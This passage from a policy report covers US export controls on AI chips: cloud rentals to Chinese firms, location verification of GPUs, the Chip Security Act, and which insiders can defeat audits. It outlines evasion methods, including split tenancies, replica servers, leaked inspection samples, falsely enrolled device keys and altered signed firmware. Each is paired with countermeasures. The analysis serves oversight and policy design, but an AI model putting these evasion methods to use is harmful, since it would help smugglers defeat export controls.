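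ByteDance is a difficult tenant because it both runs a recommender for TikTok and trains language models, and the same B200s can do either. A tenant could switch from one to the other overnight without changing the hardware. This change of use would require a licence, but an operator that rents out whole machines doesn't normally see which programs run on them.

Electricity use gives some indication of what a tenant is running. A recommendation system is busiest when people are awake and using the app, while training a large model keeps thousands of chips near full load for weeks. But recommendation systems also need training, and a tenant that wants to hide its work can vary the load. The operator would do better to require separate machines for the exempt work, with a written description of the system and its expected load, and to let an independent engineer inspect the job records. If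 a tenant says it needs 36,000 Blackwell chips for recommendations alone, an engineer could at least judge whether it has enough users to justify them.

### Dividing a tenancy

A restricted company that wants more than the threshold could rent under several names. For example, ten Singaporean companies might each rent 100 H100s in the same hall, for a TPP of about 1.6 million per company and 15.8 million in total. If they all have the same Chinese parent, an operator that traces each company's ownership will find that parent.

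If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 chips from a data center, it is unclear whether BIS counts each company separately or adds them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to providing capacity to "an entity" in one place, which suggests separate counts, and to "companies" in others, which suggests a total. Using the total seems more likely to prevent evasion, since separate counts would let an operator fill a data center with Chinese tenants as long as each rented only a small amount. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted companies from the rest, which also makes most sense if all of that capacity counts together. A cautious operator would therefore add up the capacity it rents to all restricted companies.

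Dividing the work among sites, by contrast, has a technical drawback. Suppose a tenant rents 700 H100s at each of five unconnected data centers. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, below the limit, for a total of 55.4 million. Chips training one large model must exchange results constantly, so a tenant that joins the sites into one system loses speed, and the sites may then count as linked data centers. The tenant can still serve an existing model to users, or run many small experiments, at five separate sites with little loss. The limit on linked sites therefore restricts training more than other work.

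If five independent operators own those five sites, each may follow the rule while knowing about only its own 700 chips and not the other 2,800. BIS could fix this by requiring operators to report any restricted tenant with more than, say, a tenth of the threshold, about 76 H100s, and then adding up the reports. American banks already have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a similar way, and customers who split a deposit to avoid the report commit an offence. BIS could likewise prohibit dividing a tenancy to stay below the limit.

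A corrupt operator makes all of this much easier. It can tell the tenant how close the total is to the threshold, suggest a new company name for the next batch of chips, and record two linked sites as separate. An inspector could check whether the sites are linked by looking at the network equipment, because sites that share a tenant's training job need a fast connection between them. Somebody has to pay a telecoms company for that connection, and the company keeps its own records.

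### Whether earlier rentals were legal

Besides covering future rentals, the BIS rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that restricted companies used remotely. If some of those deployments already needed a licence, their suppliers could face penalties for sales they thought were lawful.

Operators can cite BIS's January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the hardware itself would have needed a licence.

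The strongest argument for liability is that shipping a rack to Malaysia was always an export, however BIS treated cloud computing. BIS describes its older control as covering exports "for entities headquartered in" the restricted countries, and a prosecutor could argue that a rack was for ByteDance if Aolani ordered it at ByteDance's request and ByteDance would use all of it for years. The argument is stronger the more a rental resembles ownership, for example if the tenant chose the machines, paid in advance and ran the data hall with its own engineers. It is weak against an ordinary cloud company that bought GPUs without a particular customer in mind and later found a Chinese one.

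BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the existing controls already applied. A company facing a penalty would cite that phrase and the 2009 opinion to argue that it had no fair warning. A criminal case would be harder still, because prosecutors would have to show that the company acted willfully while following the agency's published position.

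That defence would not help an operator that lied. If it told a server maker that its customers were Malaysian banks when it had already signed a lease with a Chinese company, the false statement could be a violation even if the rental was legal. The defence also would not help an operator that hid its own Chinese parent, because sales to such a company already needed a licence. The old leases are therefore worth comparing with what each operator told its suppliers at the time.

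### Objections to the rule and replies

Critics have questioned who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The worry is reasonable because BIS will have to answer operators' questions about terms, such as linked data centers, that its own staff apparently didn't draft.

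BIS also issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, using its authority under a 2018 export-control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, about a month before the 90 days run out. Advance notice would have let companies point out problems with the threshold, but it would also have given Chinese tenants time to sign leases and operators time to stock up on chips, much as Liaw allegedly hurried deliveries before an earlier deadline.

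Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, objects on economic grounds that the region built data centers for customers who may no longer be able to use them. Nvidia told local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The Times found that Bitdeer and several other listed data-center companies had lost more than half their value since the end of September, over $3.5 billion in all. That period began seven weeks before the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole fall.

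Installed chips keep working, and operators can look for other tenants. But those tenants may pay less than ByteDance, and a building planned around one very large customer may be hard to fill with small ones. A Malaysian operator can also fairly complain that the exclusion for US-headquartered companies lets them get new chips without waiting for a licence, which may help them win its customers. BIS could reduce that advantage by quickly approving foreign operators that accept audits and disclose their tenants.

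Wen (2026) explains in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia appeals to investors partly because it is eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing. The rule threatens that policy as well as the region's data-centre industry. Malaysia can reasonably object to a foreign agency deciding which tenants a Malaysian company may accept in Malaysia. However, BIS has said that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter export rules, and US lawmakers want to add further controls to the annual defence bill.

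Supporters of the rule can reply that US rules have long applied to American chips abroad, and that restricting the sale of a chip achieves little if the same customer can rent it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. Executives seldom volunteer such bad news without reason, so the rule probably does restrict something that Chinese companies valued.

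It could also push some of them back towards smuggling. Alibaba and ByteDance had less need for smuggled chips while they could rent better ones legally, and they may now look for other sources. Smugglers could then charge more and offer more to a salesman or data-center manager for help. BIS decides each application individually, so it can reject or approve most of them under the same text. Approving rentals with named tenants, limited terms and regular audits would leave China with more computing power, but BIS would at least know where that power was and could have it switched off.

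## What location verification assumes about the people who run it

BIS can license a rental in Johor on condition that the chips stay there, but somebody then has to check whether they do. Location verification uses technical means to confirm where a chip is, without relying only on its owner's word. It still relies on people to enter the right serial number, protect a secret key, run the server honestly and investigate when a chip stops responding.

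Much of the later work builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They advised against relying on GPS alone, because satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data center and researchers had forged them for about $200. Methods that use internet addresses or nearby phone masts were about as easy to fool. Brass and Aarne instead recommended measuring how quickly a chip answers a message, ideally together with a registry of chips.

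### A registry of serial numbers and sites

A registry records each chip's owner and location. It would work like the resale record described earlier but start at the factory, and the server maker, the data-center operator and any later owner would each add an entry. Officials who found a GPU in Shenzhen could then look up who was last responsible for it.

BIS already requires a few data-center operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point to the Data Center Validated End User programme, which sets these requirements for sites approved to receive chips without individual licences. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

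A registry cannot stop a chip from working. Mobile networks can block stolen phones because each phone sends the network its identity number, which the network checks against a list of stolen phones. IAPS gives this as an example of remote attestation, in which a device proves something about itself from a distance. A GPU can run without such a check, and its registry entry stays the same when someone moves it.

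Somebody therefore has to compare the registry with the hardware. BIS could do this through inspections or through what Avellar and Grunewald call random return requests. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those GPUs to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The owner would struggle to bring a GPU back from China in that time.

Requests to return GPUs would add little to the work data centers already do to replace failed ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a company with Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs would replace about 610 a year. Sixty return requests would probably expose a shortfall of 5 percent and would add about a tenth to that work.

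The owner could still send a replica, or a different GPU with the right serial number. To detect this, embassy staff would need a way to switch the GPU on and have it sign a message with its device key, a secret stored in the chip that identifies it.

### Software that reports to Nvidia

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The operator can see all its GPUs on a dashboard and produce reports. The program cannot change how the GPUs run, and Nvidia said it would publish the code.

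Nvidia told Wccftech at the time that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in. It does this using the servers' readings and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a location rule for newer cloud providers outside the United States. The rule depends on Fleet Intelligence, which the providers would use to verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone has reportedly acquired.

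Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same report cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor, just across a narrow strait, or one data center from another nearby.

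A bigger problem is that the operator controls the installation. Nvidia described the readings in 2025 as "customer managed and customizable". If an operator bought 1,000 servers and installed the program on 700, every reading on its dashboard could be accurate while the other 300 were in China. Nvidia could identify the missing servers by comparing the serial numbers on the portal with the server makers' sales records. It could also send the result straight to BIS, so that the operator would not prepare the report for its own audit.

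Honest companies have a reason to cooperate. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, would adopt Nvidia's tool if doing so helped those customers get approval for GPUs, according to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive there (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An operator with missing servers would never volunteer to use the tool, so requiring it is much more useful than making it optional.

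### Measuring distance by delay

Delay measurement puts a limit on how far away a chip can be, using the time it takes to answer. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location. It also needs the chip's device key and a matching public key, which the server can use to check a signature but not to make one. The check then works as follows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
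2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip answered.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signals could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the one-way time is *T* ms, the chip is at most *D* = 200 × *T* km away. For example, if a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid answer after 2 ms, that allows 1 ms in each direction, so the chip is within 200 km.

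Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The random number takes at least 13 ms to get there and the signature takes at least another 13 ms to return, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer in less than 26 ms.

An operator can always delay a chip's answer. This can hide the fact that the chip is near, but it cannot make a distant chip look near. If a chip in Johor waits 30 ms before answering, its response time no longer rules out Shenzhen. But a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer in 2 ms, because it cannot sign a number it has not yet received. A relay computer in Singapore would receive the number in time but would not have the key to sign it.

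The limit of 200 km per millisecond does not hold for radio signals, which travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. IAPS suggests using the higher speed if an adversary might have a radio link.

| Round trip | Greatest distance at 200 km per ms | Greatest distance at 300 km per ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
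| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away. A response within 13 ms therefore rules out Hainan and the rest of the Chinese mainland, even at the higher speed. A chip in Johor should easily respond within that time. Routing its traffic through Kuala Lumpur would add about 600 km in each direction, or 6 ms to the round trip.

It is harder to show that a chip is outside China when it is close to the country. IAPS puts Seoul about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul would have to answer a server in Seoul within 4 ms to rule out China. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. In one IAPS example, data travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. Brass and Aarne tried the higher speed on real network timings and thought that perhaps more than half of chips in their reported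 locations would answer too slowly to prove they were nearby. Adding landmark servers would help, as would repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer.

The time a chip takes to sign also adds to its estimated distance from the server. At fibre speed, 5 ms of signing adds 500 km to the upper limit on that distance. The server could subtract those 5 ms, but an operator who got the chip to sign in 3 ms could then make it appear up to 200 km closer than it was. For Johor, it is safer to leave the signing time in and accept a looser limit.

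A verifier with several landmark servers can also estimate where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that use past timings to find the location that best fits all the delays. These methods are more precise than a fixed limit based on the speed of light, but easier to manipulate. An operator can shift the estimate by delaying answers to only some of the servers. A private fibre line can also make answers arrive faster than past internet traffic would suggest, though still no faster than light. The estimate can help investigators decide where to look, but the fixed limit is better for showing that a chip is outside China.

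### What each method takes on trust

A delay measurement depends less on the operator's honesty than a registry or monitoring software does, but it shifts some of that trust to the chip's maker, whoever enrolled the chip, and whoever runs the landmark server.

| What has to be true | Methods that need it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The device key stays in the chip | Delay measurement, and software that checks signatures | Nvidia designs the protection; the operator has physical access |
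| Enrolment tied the key to the right chip | Delay measurement, and software that checks signatures | Nvidia and its manufacturers |
| The record names the right owner and site | All | The server maker, reseller and operator |
| The landmark server is honest and in the right place | Delay measurement, and software that uses it | Whoever runs the server, and the data center that houses it |
| The software is unaltered | Monitoring software and delay measurement | Nvidia writes it; the operator installs it |
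| Somebody follows up on silence | All | Nvidia, the exporter or BIS |

James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain a key suitable for location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A copied key would defeat the delay check, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in China.

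Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A data-center operator has such access for years. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware. In small tests, their method correctly recognised up to 100 percent of GPUs.

A much larger fleet would be a harder test. If any two GPUs had a one in 10,000 chance of having matching fingerprints, each of Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs would match about 14 others in the fleet. Enrolment would also remain a problem, because somebody would have to record each GPU's fingerprint before it reached anyone with a reason to cheat.

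Enrolment ties a key to a chip's serial number and, later, to an owner. Nvidia can link the key to the serial number at the factory, before any reseller or data center handles the chip. If a data-center operator could enter the keys and serial numbers itself, it could list a chip that stayed in Johor under the serial number of one that had been moved elsewhere.

The factory cannot record the final owner, because nobody knows yet who that will be. That information comes from the sales chain, and a delay check cannot correct it. If a reseller names a front company as the owner of a chip in Malaysia, the check will confirm that the chip is there, but the registry will still show the wrong owner. The check also cannot show who rents the chip.

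Brass and Aarne note that landmark servers typically sit in data centers that belong to cloud or telecoms companies. If somebody secretly moved the Singapore server to Shenzhen, chips in Shenzhen could answer it in 2 ms and appear to be near Singapore. Other landmark servers could detect the move. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore but about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so the moved server's fastest possible reply to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would rise from 3 ms to 25 ms.

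Someone who controls the landmark server could also leave it in place and falsify its measurements. It would be safer for several companies to run the servers, with a result accepted only if servers from at least two of them agree. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS periodically ask exporters or end users to start the checks themselves, but this would tell a dishonest operator when to have the chips connected. The landmark servers should instead send their random numbers at times the operator cannot predict.

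Publishing the software's code lets customers check that it isn't spying on them, but also makes it easier for an operator to write an altered version. Nvidia can counter this by having the GPU sign its own readings, so that a false report from the server housing it fails verification. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence uses cryptography to verify GPUs' integrity.

That protection depends on firmware, the low-level software that runs inside the chip. An operator who can reinstall an old version may bring back security flaws that Nvidia has fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling old firmware, but judges it probably not secure enough. If so, new chips could be needed.

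IAPS sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. A corrupt data-center manager probably belongs in its middle group, which will spend a lot but doesn't want to get caught. IAPS says that resisting this group takes exceptionally secure software or hardware. Such a group may be able to extract one key in a laboratory, but it would need thousands to hide a large diversion, and a registry would flag any key used in two places.

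A smuggler can evade location verification simply by disconnecting the chips, so a GPU in Shenzhen will usually appear in the results as missing rather than as located in Shenzhen. But chips also stop responding during shipping, storage and repairs, so the verifier needs a list of the chips that should be responding and someone to ask about any that don't respond.

A deadline would make it easier to interpret a GPU's failure to respond to a location check. Suppose BIS required every GPU to respond from its stated country within 60 days of delivery. If EarthMade's 27 servers contained eight GPUs each, 216 GPUs would have failed to respond from Malaysia, regardless of the packing list. Company-1 could have said that its servers were still in boxes, but it would have had to ask for an extension and show when its building would be ready.

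Nvidia can detect that a GPU has stopped responding, but it has no power to search a building in Johor. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged something like this in his Senate testimony on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026): "No company alone can stop smuggling." He called for industry and government to work together. Nvidia could start by sending BIS a weekly list of GPUs that have stopped responding, with the last known owner of each.

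A chip could also enforce the rule itself. IAPS describes region locking, in which a chip slows down or stops if it cannot verify its location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop chips from starting without a proper licence. This would make smuggled chips much less useful even if nobody investigated. It would also put a remote off switch in hardware that hospitals and governments use, and a mistake or a stolen password could shut down honest customers' chips.

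### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

Foster is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, which does not go that far. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). They wanted makers of advanced chips to add location-verification technology before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

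The committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department many options. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to require one. Statements from the companies are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

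Congress could therefore pass the Act without any chip ever having to respond to a landmark server. If Commerce accepted company statements, it would be relying on promises much like those in the certificates English allegedly signed for his Thai companies. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that a year is too long to wait.

In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that Congress was considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report and did not name the individual bills. Scott's support makes some form of chip legislation more likely, but the Act was not yet law.

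Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name, replies that supporters want the same. It quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. That seems to answer the objection about kill switches well, but it also means the bill relies on people to follow up when chips stop reporting their location.

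The worry about spying is reasonable, because customers may not want Nvidia or the US government to know where they keep their computing power. But a delay check needs only a chip's identity and response time. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, also collects data on usage and errors, so it reveals more about a customer than the check Nvidia has objected to. Any software that communicates with outside servers can have security flaws, and Nvidia could reduce that risk by letting independent researchers test the software before it becomes compulsory.

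In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected on different grounds, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is second-hand, he supports the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia's actions are better evidence of feasibility. Within a year of announcing the software, it had a tool that used communication delay and covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

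Cost is not a strong objection either. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher annual figure is 0.5 percent of what Company-1 spent on Supermicro servers in two years.

Estimates of the time needed vary more. IAPS has suggested that deploying location tracking could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years. The difference probably depends on how much protection the system needs, since software for cooperative customers is much quicker to produce than a chip designed to resist tampering by its owner.

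It is still partly fair to call location verification "untested". Researchers have demonstrated what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has said how many GPUs its tool covers, but neither shows how well the system works against an operator who is trying to cheat. BIS or Nvidia could test this fairly cheaply by giving an independent team 100 GPUs and several months to make them appear to be in another country, then publishing how many of the false locations the system accepted.

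BIS can use the results without waiting for Congress. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can make verification a condition of an export. It could start with exports to the five countries that its November 2026 rule singles out, requiring the chips to respond to a landmark server within 60 days of delivery and the exporter to report any that do not.

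## Which checks each kind of insider can defeat

If a GPU promptly signs a message from a server in Singapore, it is near that server, unless somebody registered the wrong key for it. Few people in the supply chain could register a wrong key, but many more can put a false name on a form, vouch for a site that nobody inspected properly, or warn a customer that an auditor is coming.

### Comparison of the cases

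In the table, "alleged" means that prosecutors have described the deception in a case, and "reported" means that the deception is known only from journalists or congressional testimony. "Plausible" means that the insider's position would help but no public case records it, and "not easier" means that the position gives no real advantage. The table counts pass-through companies as outside smugglers and assumes that the chip maker records device keys at the factory.

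| Position | False end user | False deployment record | Replicas at inspection | Removal after inspection | Wrong enrolment of a device key | Hidden tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside smuggler | Alleged | Plausible | Reported | Plausible | Not easier | Plausible |
| Reseller | Alleged | Alleged | Plausible | Plausible | Not easier | Not easier |
| Server maker's sales executive | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Plausible | Not easier | Plausible |
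| Server maker's factory or service technician | Not easier | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Not easier |
| Data-center operator | Alleged | Alleged | Plausible | Reported | Not easier | Plausible |
| Chip maker's employee | Alleged | Alleged | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

Nine of the twelve deceptions on record are false end users or false deployment records. Outsiders can name a false end user without an insider's help, and Dennis found shell companies and false paperwork in all four federal cases he compared. An insider becomes useful when the seller starts asking questions. English ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company and had no insider to confirm the story. The chip maker tried to verify the company, failed, and the sale collapsed. Flying Tiger told much the same lie to order 130 servers in Taiwan, but its order went through because an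 Nvidia manager allegedly told his superiors that the verification was complete.

The false deployment records come mainly from the same Taiwanese case. According to 何, the conspirators tried to forge documents stating that the 130 servers had been installed in Taiwan. The data-center operator's entries in the first two columns are the weakest of those marked "alleged", because they rest on the indictment of a project manager at Chief Telecom whose role in the scheme is unclear.

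There is better evidence for the replicas, since cameras filmed Sun preparing them and he has pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice. But replicas don't require an insider. Gregory Allen testified about smugglers who copied serial numbers onto other machines, apparently without an insider's help. In the Supermicro-linked case, Steven Chang allegedly arranged a friendly auditor, so even a poor replica would pass. A factory technician could supply replicas with a genuine chassis and genuine labels that would pass an honest audit, though no public case describes this.

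The only account of servers leaving after a successful inspection is The Information's story about DeepSeek. It doesn't establish that the data centers' staff took part, although somebody in control of the building had to let the servers out. A sales executive could help remove servers by making sure nobody from the server maker went back, and a reseller could write an invoice for a sale that never happened.

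No recorded case involves a hidden tenant, probably because operators had little reason to hide one. Most rentals to Chinese companies needed no licence before 19 November 2026. Operators must now get a licence or turn away a large customer, so such cases are likely to appear.

The enrolment column is empty for a similar reason. When these schemes were running, hardly anybody asked a GPU to prove its identity with a signature, so smugglers had little reason to attack that check. Investigators also find crude schemes more easily than sophisticated ones. The cases therefore can't show that device keys are safe from insiders. Whether they are safe depends on what each insider's access allows them to do.

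### Why most insiders gain little against a technical check

The Nvidia manager worked for the company that designs the chips and their keys, so his case is a useful test of which checks an insider there can defeat. He is the first Nvidia employee known to have been indicted over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) quotes prosecutors calling him the "key figure" responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs".

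The distribution manager allegedly helped obtain an allocation of servers and took part in inspecting the data center, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia employee charged in Taiwan over alleged illegal AI chip exports* (2026). Prosecutors also say he concealed that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying for the servers. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026) notes that nobody has alleged hacking or counterfeit hardware. A distribution manager can't forge a GPU's signature, and neither can a customer, but the alleged scheme apparently didn't require it.

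Insiders also know the procedures. 何 reports that, according to prosecutors, the accused employees fully understood the internal controls at Nvidia and Supermicro. Someone who knows that an order of eight or more servers triggers a site visit can prepare for it. Knowing how a signature check works is much less useful, because the check relies on a secret that stays inside the chip.

Having chips in its building for years doesn't make it any easier or cheaper for a data-center operator to extract their keys. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia's protection isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks, and mention focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might succeed. A smuggler who has bought a GPU through a front company can take it to a laboratory with the same tools.

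The attack is profitable only if extracting a key costs less than the markup on the chip. The Next Web reports that B300 servers sell in China for about twice the US price. For a server that costs $281,000, as each of EarthMade's did, that is a markup of about $35,000 per GPU. Tee and Happel give no cost per chip for the attack. If a practised laboratory could do it for $1,000, location checks would be far less useful against outsiders and insiders alike.

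Most insiders therefore make cheap deceptions work and do little to make expensive technical attacks easier. This matters when reading assessments of verification methods. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods against three adversaries, all on the buyer's side: state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and companies set up to broker illegal sales. They give on-site inspections their highest rating for effectiveness, which is reasonable if the inspector is honest, but an inspection by a friendly auditor would be worse than no inspection, because the seller would stop asking questions. They also let an exporter's own staff carry out several of the document checks, and they acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner.

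### Enrolment, repair and firmware signing

Three groups of employees could defeat a remote location check without extracting a chip's private key, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting that key as the main security issue in such checks.

A clerk who enrols keys could register one that no GPU holds. Whoever had that key could then answer for a GPU that had left the country. The signature would be valid, so nobody looking only at the results would notice. A dishonest clerk could easily do this for many chips, whereas a laboratory has to attack them one at a time.

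Repair staff have a legitimate reason to replace one GPU with another in the records, so they could report working GPUs as broken and sell them. But this is a slow way to divert chips if somebody monitors the number of replacements. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. A technician who doubled that number could steal another 45. To steal 1,000 in a year, the technician would have to report more than twenty times the usual number of failures. Replacement rates vary between sites and models, so the server maker would have to compare each site with others that run the same hardware to notice an excess.

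Firmware is the most serious exception. A GPU is supposed to accept new firmware only if the chip maker has signed it, so a person who could get altered firmware signed might change how every GPU of that model responds to a location check. Very few people should have that power. Companies usually keep a signing key in a separate, tamper-resistant device and require several employees to approve each use. A chip maker could also publish a record of every firmware version it signs, so outsiders could see if a GPU was running an unlisted version.

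These employees don't seem to appear in any of the public cases. If location checks become compulsory, smugglers will have more reason to approach them.

### Who chooses the sample

Random sampling works well when only some of a site's servers are replicas or missing. If 10 percent are, an inspector who picks 30 at random and tests them in operation has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of detecting at least one.

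If the host chooses which 30 servers to show the inspector, it will choose genuine ones, and the inspector will find nothing wrong even if nine tenths of the servers at the site are fake.

An insider can also spoil a random sample by leaking it to the host before the inspection. On average, three of the 30 sampled servers will be false, so a host that gets the list a day early has only about three to cover up, perhaps by moving labels or claiming that those servers are under repair. The inspector should therefore draw the sample on site, from a list supplied by the server maker.

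Accepting a host's claim that a server is out of order, without following it up, weakens the inspection in a similar way, because a dishonest host will use the excuse only for false servers. If the inspector tolerates one excuse, the chance of catching the host falls from 96 to 82 percent. It falls to 59 percent with two excuses and 35 percent with three. The inspector could make up for three excuses by testing 78 servers instead of 30, but it would take less work to treat every excused server as unverified until somebody has seen it working.

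### Random selection by the inspector

Choosing the servers at random stops a host from showing only its genuine machines, and it costs very little once an inspector is on site. If each test takes 20 minutes, testing 30 servers takes ten hours, or one working day for two people. Travel and access cost more. Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections labour-intensive and suggest keeping them for high-risk exports.

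Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper version, in which a data center employee walks through the building with a camera while an auditor gives directions by video. The auditor can ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live. They warn, though, that AI-generated video could replace a live feed, and they rate the method below a physical visit. An insider could more simply film a different building. The auditor could guard against that by having the chosen servers sign a message during the call and timing their replies.

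The remaining problem is a corrupt inspector. In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse employees of both companies that had to inspect the site. Random selection would have made no difference there if the person holding the list was part of the scheme.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit independent auditors, which it doesn't do now. Accreditation wouldn't be enough if the exporter could choose and pay the auditor, because a strict auditor might not be hired again. BIS could collect a fee from exporters and assign the auditor itself, sending a different person each visit. The auditor should also be able to confirm who is showing them around. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send its representatives' names and credentials in advance, which would have made it harder for Sun to pose as "Michael" from the law firm.

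### A signed reply from every powered-on chip

GPUs can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine Nvidia chips with current security updates, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. An inspector could therefore have every GPU at a working site sign a fresh message, and compare the signatures with the server maker's list. The replicas in Company-1's warehouses could not have produced such signatures.

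At a site that is already running, the replies take little extra work, so the inspector can check every server. If 10 percent of the servers were missing, a full check would find all the missing ones, while a sample would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A random sample is still the practical choice for boxed servers, because someone has to unpack them and supply power.

The inspector has to either disconnect the servers from outside networks first or time the replies, because a signature identifies the chip that replied but not its location. The inspector should also bring the software that checks the signatures, because reading the result on the operator's own screen would mean trusting the operator.

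A sales executive, reseller or data-center operator can do very little to fake a chip's signed reply, but staff who enrol keys or sign firmware could still fake one. The reply also can't show who is using the chip, so a hall of genuine GPUs rented to a Chinese company through a front would pass the check.

### Enrolment at the factory by someone other than the seller

The person who enrols a key shouldn't earn a commission on the sale. If enrolment happens at the factory, before anyone knows who will buy the chip, a smuggler would have to bribe an employee there without knowing which chips to ask for.

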